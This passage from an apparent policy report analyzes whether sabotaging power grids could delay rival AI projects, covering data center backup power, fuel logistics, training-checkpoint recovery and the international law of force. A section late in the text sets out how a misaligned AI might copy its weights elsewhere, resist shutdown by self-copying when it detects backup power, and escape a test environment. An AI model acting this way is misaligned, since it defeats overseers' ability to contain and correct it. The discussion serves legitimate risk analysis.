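The longest times are for power shortages, and neither Serbia nor Ukraine lost all power for months. An outage could last as long as it takes to replace a transformer, but none of these cases is an example, since rerouting, temporary equipment, shared spares and emergency purchases would all have to fail. Such an outage is more likely for a very large load, because its power is harder to reroute than a town's.

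A government that wanted to delay a rival's AI project by six months could not rely on a single attack. One act of sabotage has usually cut power for days at most. Russia has caused shortages lasting months, but only by attacking the grid repeatedly during a major war. It still has not controlled who goes without power, because Ukraine's operators decide every day how to share out what is left. Serbia's utility also set its own priorities, restoring power to hospitals and bakeries first. A government that considered its AI project essential to national survival could put the data center near the top of the list of users to supply first.

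## Would the data center lose power?

Most data centers have batteries and diesel generators that can keep them running for a day or more without the grid, and a few produce their own electricity and hardly use the grid. A site would lose power within minutes only if its owner had chosen not to have generators, as some AI developers have begun to do.

### From the grid to batteries to diesel

When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over instantly. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three common types. A centralized UPS has a bank of batteries and typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. A rack-mounted UPS also uses batteries but serves only 3 or 4 kilowatts. A rotary UPS uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a diesel engine starts. After a brief disturbance, battery systems usually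 return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, while a rotary system typically stays on its engine until staff switch it back.

The batteries only have to last until the generators are running, which typically takes 10 to 30 seconds, according to Mission Critical's *Capex vs opex data center operators shift their focus*. The equipment maker ABB puts battery runtime at 2 to 10 minutes. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, a white paper by jasonagee, finds that the usual runtime has fallen from 30 minutes in 2010 to about 5 minutes in the largest new data centers, with published figures ranging from 1 to 30 minutes. The main engineering standards require the batteries to carry the load until the generators take over, with some margin, but don't specify a number of minutes.

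Five minutes is ten times as long as a slow but normal generator start, so there is time to try again if one fails. If too many fail, the chips lose power when the batteries run out. The white paper therefore defends short battery times only where a site has at least one spare generator and maintains all its generators properly. The cooling equipment also needs backup power, because the computers cannot run for long without cooling.

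Large sites often have hundreds of generators of 2 to 4 megawatts each, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. By the end of 2025, Virginia had issued permits for more than 10,500 of them at data centers, with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts.

### The July 2024 load loss

An ordinary equipment failure in Northern Virginia showed how quickly data centers move to backup power. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, and automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect it. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. Over the same period, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it because data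 centers switched to backup power.

The data centers' own protective equipment, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power, even though the voltage recovered after each dip. Some sites count voltage dips, switch to backup if several come close together, and stay there until staff reconnect them by hand. According to NERC, this explains most of the loss. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours after a disturbance that had lasted less than a minute and a half.

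A foreign government watching the grid would have seen demand fall by more than the largest AI data center draws at its peak. It might have concluded that the computers had stopped, even though they were still running on another source of electricity.

The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal before operators lowered it. NERC judged that neither was dangerous this time. But grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, and had never seen a fault cause so much demand to drop at once.

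Another 1,500 megawatts of demand disconnected from the same area's grid in February 2025. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure on one line led to the loss of about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4% of PJM's total demand and the largest such loss it has ever experienced. The first data centers to disconnect pushed the voltage up, which caused a second wave to disconnect. PJM's operators restored the balance between supply and demand in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC allows, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

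Damaging a line to cut off one data center could also send many others nearby to backup power for hours, even though the grid could still supply them. The government that caused the damage could not predict exactly which data centers would disconnect from the grid.

### Rules for staying connected

"Ride-through" is a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. After the 2024 event, NERC advised grid operators to study how much demand a single fault could remove and to agree with large customers on how fast those customers may reconnect. The sudden return of a large load can cause as much trouble as its loss.

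NERC later found that most of the organizations it oversees lacked adequate procedures for data centers. In May 2026 it issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions." They include building better computer models of data centers, testing sites before they open, and recording how they behave during faults. Grid operators should also have direct communication with the sites to give instructions in an emergency. Recipients had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalize them for failing to act. The problem is urgent because, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), large loads can drop off in seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* also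 lists a voluntary guideline on reducing these risks.

Regulators are introducing binding rules. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the July 2026 event, gave NERC until December 31 to submit the first standards. These passed their final ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM does not expect national ride-through requirements until 2027. Texas regulators approved their own in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

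With ride-through rules, fewer other data centers should switch to their generators when one line is damaged. These rules cannot help a site that has lost its supply completely. The new communication links could make an orderly disconnection easier, because a grid operator could warn the site and prepare for the drop in demand.

### How long the fuel lasts

Once the generators are running, how long they can last depends on the amount of diesel on site. The Uptime Institute, whose Tier Standard is a widely used measure of data center reliability, requires enough fuel for at least 12 hours, according to Mission Critical. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives a figure of up to 48 hours for the company's data centers. ABB gives a range of 24 to 72 hours, and Latitude Media mentions up to 96.

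Operators can stretch the fuel by shutting down some of the computers or by bringing in more diesel. Let T be the number of hours the stored fuel would last at full load, s the share of the normal load that stays on, and r the rate of deliveries as a share of what the site burns at full load. The fuel then lasts

T ÷ (s − r)

hours, and it lasts indefinitely if r is at least as large as s. A site with 48 hours of fuel could run for four days at half load, or at full load if trucks delivered half of what it burned.

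Keeping the biggest sites supplied with diesel would be difficult. A diesel generator produces roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, so a 500-megawatt data center would burn about 860,000 gallons a day. Delivering that much would take around 95 9,000-gallon tanker trucks a day, or one every 15 minutes. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls refueling a site of this size during an outage nearly impossible, but the company sells gas generators that compete with diesel. If only one site lost power, a rich company with good road access and a priority fuel contract might manage for a while. In a regional blackout, it would be competing with hospitals and water utilities for fuel and trucks.

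An international crisis could also make diesel scarce or expensive. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that conflicts in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere.

Few backup generators have had to run for several weeks. Microsoft says its own run for less than three hours a year, and only to check that they work. A 27-day outage would require 648 hours, more than they would run in 200 years at that rate. Some manufacturers rate their generators for unlimited hours, and large sites have spares, but breakdowns would probably reduce the available power as the weeks went by.

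### Why training sites may have less backup

An ordinary cloud data center runs live services. Microsoft's customers include hospitals, transport systems and emergency services, which would notice an outage immediately. Interrupting an AI training run is expensive, but its developers can usually resume it from a saved checkpoint. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* gives this as one reason AI companies accept less reliable power for training than for serving customers.

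Supercomputer centers had already moved in this direction. Uptime Institute's *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently* explains that their storage systems and network switches usually have redundant power supplies because the whole machine depends on them. A designer can protect this small amount of essential equipment without protecting every processor in the same way.

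Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI data center design that goes further. The company chooses a site with very reliable grid power and omits on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) and duplicate power connections for its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the AI computing. This lowers costs and gets the data center running sooner. Microsoft aims for 99.99% availability at what 99.9% would normally cost.

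An availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year:

0.0001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.88 hours

That estimate may be sensible for storms and equipment failures, but a single four-day outage would use up almost 110 years of the allowance. If sabotage cut off the grid supply to a site of this design, the GPUs would stop at once, although other equipment might still have backup power.

Owners leave out backup power for commercial reasons, so they could change their minds. Microsoft wants its AI sites to handle many kinds of work, and a company that moves its chips from training to serving customers has much more to lose from an outage. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that serving AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose over $11 million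 in revenue for each hour of downtime. Diesel generators cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, according to estimates cited by Latitude Media, so backing up the whole site would cost about $1 billion, or less than four days of revenue.

MAIM relies on public threats of sabotage. These threats would give data center owners another reason to buy generators, which would make the threats less effective.

### Sites with their own power plants

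An off-grid campus would keep its power because it doesn't use the grid. Other campuses draw on both the grid and their own plant, so the effect of an outage depends on how much power the plant can generate. In examples from Holbrook and colleagues, a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of its own generation could supply itself if it can separate safely from the grid. With only 250 megawatts, it would have to shut down three-quarters of its load or find another source.

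Some sites generate all their own electricity and sell the surplus to the grid. They don't need power from the grid, but they are still connected to it, so a grid disturbance can affect them.

Thomas counts 59 US data centers that plan to build about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts was operating in mid-2026, and about 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. He expects 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts by the end of the year, close to Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity. Holbrook and colleagues also count firm equipment orders for about 75 gigawatts more, which suggests that many of the plans are serious. BloombergNEF found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating worldwide and about 114 gigawatts planned, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to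 Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Far fewer sites would be independent of the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on their own power. If 90 gigawatts is a little over a quarter of planned US capacity, the total is somewhat less than 360 gigawatts. These 12 projects would then make up around 3% of it, though this is a rough estimate because the two counts come from different firms. The share is probably higher among the projects that would most worry a rival government, because leading AI developers are behind many of the largest on-site plants.

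A campus with its own power plant depends on its fuel supply instead of the grid. Most of these plants burn natural gas or use it in fuel cells. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the site needs a contract that guarantees delivery, not just a nearby pipeline, because the pipeline company can cut back customers without such a contract when capacity is short. Some designs include stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn a second fuel.

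Independence from the grid also reduces reliability. A large grid smooths out sudden changes in demand, which an isolated plant has to handle alone. At an early AI site with gas turbines, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and the developer added large batteries to protect the machines. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect 99% or 99.9% availability when running alone, which means between 9 and 88 hours of downtime a year. Axios reports that turbines at a small off-grid data center failed for 24 hours in July 2026, but the site kept running on diesel generators.

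Many developers therefore plan to connect to the grid later and keep their own gas plants as backup. Such a campus would be harder to stop by cutting transmission lines than an ordinary data center, because it could run for as long as gas kept arriving. It would also be more reliable than an off-grid campus, because the grid could take over if its plant broke down.

### Three sites compared

The table compares three hypothetical 500-megawatt sites that lose all grid supply for four days, roughly the length of the Moore County outage, or for 27 days, the time repairs took at Metcalf. The site with generators has 48 hours of diesel, and the site with its own power plant can run independently of the grid.

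| Time without grid supply | Grid only | Grid with generators | Own plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Off; any batteries ran out within minutes | Running at full load | Running normally |
| 4 days | Off | Off by day 3 at full load without deliveries; still running if it halved its load at the start | Running if gas keeps arriving |
| 27 days | Off, unless temporary generators have arrived | Full load only with about 95 truckloads of diesel a day; about 7% of its load on stored fuel alone | Running if gas keeps arriving, perhaps with short interruptions |

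The "grid only" column describes the worst case for a data center. A data center with a second route to the grid might be affected as little as PG&E's customers were after Metcalf, if the remaining lines could carry its load.

Temporary generators could also shorten a long outage. Thomas reports that one manufacturer says it can install a trailer-mounted 35-megawatt gas turbine in 14 days. A 500-megawatt site would need 15 of these turbines, which are in very short supply, plus fuel. But an AI company with several campuses might be able to move some from another site, and a government that considered the project vital could help it find more.

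Even the 7% in the table is about 37 megawatts, enough to run thousands of AI chips. The operators would choose which chips to keep on. If they saved the fuel for the project that had worried the attacker, part of that project could keep running while the outage shut down nearly everything else in the building.

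## Would a power cut stop the AI, or only delay it?

Cutting the power stops a data center's chips but does not erase the model. Its weights are files on storage drives, which keep their contents without electricity, as a switched-off laptop does. An interrupted training run can resume later. If the AI was serving customers, other sites can usually take over. If a misaligned AI had already copied itself elsewhere, the cut stops only the copies in that building.

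### Training runs can resume

While a model trains, its developers regularly save checkpoints. After an interruption, they load the latest one and continue from there. If the run has to wait for its own site to recover, then

delay ≈ length of the outage + work since the last checkpoint + time to restart

A sudden power cut would destroy the work done since the last checkpoint, which is usually a small loss. In runs with around 100,000 GPUs, developers commonly save a lasting checkpoint every 100 training steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from failures. Checkpoints are therefore about 33 minutes apart, and a sudden stop would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average. Losses can be larger in smaller projects. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, found an average loss of 0.98 hours across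 23 runs that ended abnormally. A loss of that size would add only about 1% to the delay from a four-day outage.

Developers also get plenty of practice at restarting, because hardware fails often. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes an earlier large training run that restarted more than 105 times, with power outages among the causes, and never ran longer than 2.8 days without a break. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), reports that at that scale something fails about every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes. Meta, where most of them work, has split its GPUs into groups that each train on a different part of the data and regularly combine their results. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This shortens the stall to about three minutes and raises the share of time spent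 on useful training from 44% to 80%.

A cluster of this size fills several neighboring buildings, and Meta's design keeps each group within one building, so a training run could in principle lose a building and continue more slowly. But Meta designed the system to handle failures of single chips and servers, and neighboring buildings may share a power supply.

Restarting after a campus-wide blackout would take longer than ten minutes. Staff would have to bring back the cooling, storage and network in the right order, and some machines would probably fail to restart. This could add hours or perhaps days to the delay.

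The developer may not have to wait for the site to regain power if it has a copy of the checkpoint somewhere else. A checkpoint stored only at the site that lost power is safe, but nobody can use it until the power returns. The other site also needs enough suitable chips, though not necessarily the same number. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system called WeChat-YATT that can resume on a cluster with a different number of GPUs. The system also tries to save an extra checkpoint when it is about to lose its chips to another job. A data center running on batteries would have a few minutes to save one too.

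### An example: losing 30% of a developer's computing power

Suppose one site has 30% of a developer's computing power and loses its entire electricity supply, including any backup. Let a fleet-day be the work that all the developer's chips together do in a day. Then

fleet-days lost = share of the fleet without power × days without power

If an outage lasts four days, about as long as the one in Moore County, the loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 fleet-days. If it lasts 27 days, the time repairs took at Metcalf, the loss is 0.3 × 27 = 8.1 fleet-days.

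This assumes that all the chips are equally useful and would have been busy, that the other sites are unaffected, that the site without power restarts as soon as power returns, and that the developer cannot get more chips in the meantime. If the site had 48 hours of diesel, each loss would be 0.6 fleet-days smaller. The table shows what happens if the developer rents replacements or if several sites lose power together.

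| Case | Fleet-days lost in 4 days | Fleet-days lost in 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 30% of the fleet | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| The same site, but the developer rents half the missing capacity from others | 0.6 | About 4 |
| Several sites with 60% of the fleet | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Several sites with 90% of the fleet | 3.6 | 24.3 |

Fleet-days measure the developer's total loss, which can differ greatly from the delay to the project that worried the attacker. If that project used the whole site that lost power and could not move, a 27-day outage would delay it by 27 days, even though the fleet lost only 8.1 days of work. If the developer could move the project within a day by displacing less urgent work, it would lose one day. The fleet would still lose 8.1 days, but customers and other research teams would bear nearly all of that loss.

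Moving the project gets harder as more sites lose power. With one site out, it would need about 43% of the chips that still had power (30 ÷ 70). With 60% of the fleet out, it would need 75% of them. With 80% out, the remaining chips could run it at only two-thirds of its normal speed, so a 27-day outage would set it back about ten days, including the day spent moving. An attack on many sites therefore causes a greater loss than the sum of the separate outages, because it also removes the spare capacity that would have reduced the loss.

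The developer may make up the lost work in less time than it took to lose. If its fleet has doubled by then, work that would take today's fleet 8.1 days will take about four.

### Services can move to other sites

A model in public use normally runs in several data centers, so losing one reduces the capacity to serve it but doesn't remove the model. The remaining sites can handle all the work if they have enough spare capacity. In the example, at least three in ten of their chips would need to have been idle before the power cut. Otherwise the developer would have to limit use, accept slower answers or switch some customers to a smaller model.

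The closest real test came in early March 2026, when Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press story, that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power delivery, and that firefighting caused water damage. The disruption seemed to be local and limited. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame explained that Amazon generally sets up its services so that if a single data center fails, others nearby take over with little effect on service. But if several fail together, the rest may not have enough capacity for all the work.

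Amazon groups its data centers into zones, with at least three in each region, so that a fire or power failure in one should not stop the others. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Standard recovery plans did not cover such a loss, and many of Amazon's core services failed there, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

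Customers who had prepared could continue elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Amazon advised customers to move whatever they could reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. Customers were responsible for making those backups, so some were probably much better off than others. An AI developer with a copy of its weights on another continent would be one of the better-off customers.

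After drones hit its data centers, Amazon expected to take several months to fully restore its Middle East cloud operations, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. That estimate is a poor guide to how long grid damage would stop a data center, because if only a substation had failed, the computers would have been ready to run again once the power came back.

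### How much would destroying the chips delay AI?

Destroying a rival's chips should delay it for longer than cutting off their power, so estimates of the first help to put a limit on the second. A researcher whom Delaney mentored has built a quantitative model of how much the destruction of computing hardware would set back the United States and China. It measures progress in "effective compute":

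effective compute = physical computing power × efficiency of the algorithms

If better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given ability, the same chips have twice the effective compute. In the model, a certain level of effective compute represents a dangerous AI system, and the delay caused by an attack is how much later a country would reach that level.

The researcher used a forecast of computing power by the AI forecaster Romeo Dean and Epoch AI's data to estimate each country's share and how it is divided among sites. For software progress, they used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more computing power also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They then varied the share of computing power destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continued, and whether the victim gave its surviving chips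 to its leading developer.

The scenarios come in three sizes:

- In the minimal scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50% to 90% of existing computing power has surprisingly little effect, because new chips soon replace what was lost. Attacking the supply chain can cause a much longer delay, but only if it happens early, before the victim has installed most of the chips it needs.
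- In the medium scenario, the attacker hits both at once. The longest possible delay does not grow much, but the attack stays effective until later in the race.
- In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the country's computing power and then 90% of whatever it adds each month. This slows progress far more, but it means waging a long war against the victim's AI industry.

Even extensive attacks delay development by roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years in any scenario, because by then most of the chips are in place and the algorithms are improving quickly. A successful attack would also require hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country.

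Pooling the surviving chips offsets much of the loss. The model assumes that a government could transfer 90% of them to the leading developer, which would stop serving customers and use them only for AI research. This nearly cancels out the medium attack. In some smaller attacks, the leading developer ends up with more computing power than it would have had without any attack. For example, if the leader had 25% of the country's chips and lost them all, receiving 90% of the remaining 75% would give it 67.5% of the original total, or 2.7 times what it started with.

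These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the victim keeps racing and pays for new data centers on the original schedule. The researcher expects attacks to scare off private investors and insurers, so the delay could be longer if the government did not step in. It could be shorter if the estimate of the victim's future computing power is too low. The model is also built around a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and if that loop is weaker than assumed, the numbers would change in ways that are hard to predict. The finding that new chips and pooling erode the effect of a single attack seems more reliable than any particular number of years.

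### Why damage to power lines should usually delay less

The model covers destroyed chips but not outages, so the following is an inference. Someone must build a new chip to replace a destroyed one, but a chip that loses electricity can work again once the power returns or its owner moves it to another building. Damage to power lines should therefore usually cause a shorter delay than destroying the chips they supply.

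If an attacker somehow cut the power to 90% of a country's AI chips for 27 days, the country would lose 24.3 days of its total AI work, as shown in the fleet-day table. The delay would be under a month even if nobody pooled the remaining chips. Delaying the work by a year this way would take an outage of more than a year at nearly every site, far beyond anything that happened in Serbia or Ukraine.

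A power cut could sometimes do more than delay the AI. If a large site lost a transformer that took two years to replace, and had no other way to get power, its chips might be out of date by the time they ran again. Destroyed chips can be replaced within months, but a building without power can't run any chips, old or new. Where electricity is scarcer than chips, damage to the power supply could last longer than damage to the chips. But an owner with billions of dollars of idle chips would have a strong reason to find temporary generators or move the chips to a site that had power.

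The researcher's warning about the quality of the delay also applies to outages. An attacker wants time for the two sides to negotiate or make AI safer. But a country that has just been attacked is likely to trust its rival less, hide its projects in protected sites under military control, and work harder on AI that could defend it. Some of the time gained would then go into making the situation more dangerous.

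### A misaligned AI with copies elsewhere

Attacking a rival's power supply at least slows the rival down. The same attack may achieve almost nothing against a misaligned AI that has spread, because people need to stop every copy that could do serious harm or make new copies.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 4 terabytes, which 20 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could hold. A working system would need some extra memory, but a copy could run on a few dozen chips in an ordinary data center that nobody associates with advanced AI.

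Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of finding and stopping any one copy, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of stopping all of them is

0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of copies. For ten copies it is about 35%, and for fifty it is about 0.5%. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, since a method that found one copy might find many. But cutting the power at a single site, however reliably, improves the odds for that site only.

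A power cut could still weaken the AI. If most of the chips it was using were in one large data center, it would have to run fewer copies or work more slowly, which might give people a better chance of stopping the rest. The cut would not stop the AI completely, though, and the people in charge might wrongly think it had.

Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, examined this kind of emergency in more detail in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event. He considers only the most extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and is an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He wanted options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out quickly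 and alone.

Vermeer's list leaves out attacks on the electricity supply. According to a footnote, Vermeer briefly considered physical strikes on power or computing infrastructure but set them aside because they would be hard to scale up to global reach. The main text separately excludes cutting power to data centers, one of several "more-localized" measures, because the paper is about an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer still thought such measures would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy against various kinds of rogue AI.

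The options that did make the list all had serious problems. Nuclear explosions in space could create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground, but nobody knows how well this would work, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. A global internet shutdown would be very hard to achieve and would cripple services that people depend on. Specialized AI tools that hunt the rogue system are still speculative and might also escape control. Vermeer concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

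Vermeer's test for electromagnetic pulses is just as useful for blackouts. The measure must reduce the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduces people's ability to respond. If the AI could restore itself from backups, destroying the power and communications people needed to fight it would be extremely counterproductive. A blackout that stopped one copy of the AI along with the region's police, hospitals and engineers could easily fail this test.

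### When a short delay could matter

The case for cutting the power is strongest when the AI still runs at only one or two known sites. If it has begun to resist its operators, no copy is running anywhere else, and its chips have no backup power, a cut would stop it completely. Even a four-day outage would give staff time to take the weights offline, change passwords, examine the logs and search for copies. If they did this well, the stop would be permanent, because nobody would restart the system when the power returned.

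The delay could be more valuable if the AI were improving itself quickly. If it were making a year's progress each month, stopping it for four days would hold back about seven weeks of progress. People would still have only four days to act, but the AI they faced afterward would be much less capable than if they had let it run.

This argument is a good reason for governments to be able to cut a data center's power quickly, but a weaker reason to damage equipment. At home, a government could cut the power just as well by opening a switch. Abroad, the government that damaged the equipment could not enter the building to secure the weights. It would have to rely on the owners, or on the government whose grid it had just attacked, to secure them during the outage. They might do so if they knew they had lost control of the AI. If they believed a rival had sabotaged them, they would probably hurry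 to turn the system back on.

The opportunity to contain a misaligned AI ends when a copy starts running somewhere that people cannot find or reach. The time available is therefore

time available = time when the first such copy starts − time when people recognize the danger

and a decision, the cut itself and any hours on backup power all have to fit into it. If the AI spreads before anyone notices, the result is negative and the opportunity has already passed.

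The opportunity to stop the AI could pass very quickly. Sending a 4-terabyte file takes about 53 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limited all outgoing data to 100 megabits a second, it would take 3.7 days, which would give people a realistic chance to notice and respond. Slow connections, close monitoring and good security could therefore do more to preserve that opportunity than any plan to attack substations.

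Stored copies matter less than running ones, since a backup does nothing until someone loads it. But the staff have to secure each stored copy, and some may be in the wrong hands. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. If it did, cutting power to the American data center would leave a usable copy in China.

Cutting the power could even make things worse at a site with generators. The AI would keep running for a day or more and might recognize the switch to backup power as a sign that people were trying to stop it. If it still had a network connection, it could use that time to copy itself. Disconnecting the network first would deal with the more urgent danger without damaging anything.

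Recognizing the problem may be the hardest part. In RAND's exercise, this came a week into the crisis, after the AI agents had spread. Real investigators might be faster, especially if the developer's monitoring caught the problem. But OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows that an AI can get beyond its test environment before its developer stops it.

Large data centers may also become less important over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across many sites will eventually make it possible to advance AI without them. A government could not then stop a project by disabling a small group of sites.

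## Would it be lawful, and what would it do to civilians?

Domestic law determines whether a government may cut the power to a data center on its own territory. A state that damages another country's grid must satisfy two separate sets of international rules. One governs whether it may use force at all. The other, the law of armed conflict, governs whether it may hit this particular target given the harm to civilians. A state acting in self-defense can therefore still commit a war crime, and sparing civilians does not make an act of aggression lawful.

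### The ban on force

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions. The affected state can consent, the Security Council can authorize the action, or a state can defend itself against an armed attack that is under way or imminent.

If a government lost control of a data center and asked its neighbors for help, its consent would provide the legal basis for an attack. The Security Council is unlikely to authorize an attack on an American or Chinese AI project, because both countries have a veto. So in most of the cases that worry people, the attacker would have to claim self-defense.

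Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs." Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack to begin, but many governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A looser modern version lets a state act when it has its last chance to stop an attack that the enemy has already decided on.

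Preventive force, which is used against a danger that might emerge later, goes beyond what either test allows, and most governments and lawyers consider it illegal. The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel argued Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions.

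Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have drafted a treaty clause that would give states a right to act early. *Article XII*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let member states take "Protective Actions" against anyone violating the ban. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and the "physical disablement of specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development." Except in emergencies, states would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. A line built for one AI site would probably count as an asset "directly enabling" its work, but it's less clear that a city's substation would.

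The draft relies on Article 51. A version with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also cites the Security Council's powers and the international effort to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Neither precedent fits well. A state that thinks it sees a threat can't use the Council's powers on its own. The effort against Iran shows that states do sabotage and bomb each other's dangerous projects, but many lawyers consider the bombing illegal.

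A treaty could still serve as a form of advance consent among its members, but the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A treaty also could not take away the rights of a state that refused to join, so the clause would be weakest against the country most likely to need stopping.

### Is a bid for AI dominance an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such sabotage can be lawful. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is already coercing everyone else, and a rival that threatens sabotage is only defending itself.

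Under the UN Charter, the right of self-defense depends on an "armed attack"; the Charter does not use the older phrase "act of war." In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The court also found no general rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. If building a nuclear missile is not an armed attack, training an AI model is hard to describe as one. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

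Their analysis predates MAIM and deals with ordinary competition, so Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that it never considered a system able to disarm every rival at once. Suppose a government had solid evidence that another state would finish such a system within weeks and had decided to use it for conquest. That government would have a serious legal argument under the last-chance version of imminence. But it would need evidence of the rival's intentions as well as its abilities, and Arnold's objections suggest even the abilities would be hard to judge from outside.

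The argument justifies too much unless it requires evidence of intent. Without that requirement, it would imply that the Soviet Union could have lawfully attacked the American atomic bomb project in 1945.

Hendrycks and Khoja have found a real gap in international law, though. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law concentrates on the start and conduct of wars and fails to address the military preparations states make in peacetime. A technology that could decide a war before it began would make this gap much more serious. Governments could fill the gap with an agreement on AI, but it doesn't give any of them a right to attack.

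Loss of control leads to a different argument, because a misaligned AI may threaten other countries even if its host government doesn't intend it to. If the AI were already attacking them from a data center that the host could not shut down, they might rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which the United States and some other countries use to justify force against terrorists on the territory of a state that does not or cannot stop them. Many states reject the doctrine, and nobody has tested it on software. The case for force would still be stronger than it is against a rival's research, because an attack would already be happening.

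A government planning such an attack might plead necessity, meaning that breaking a rule is its only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not allow this plea for breaches of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression.

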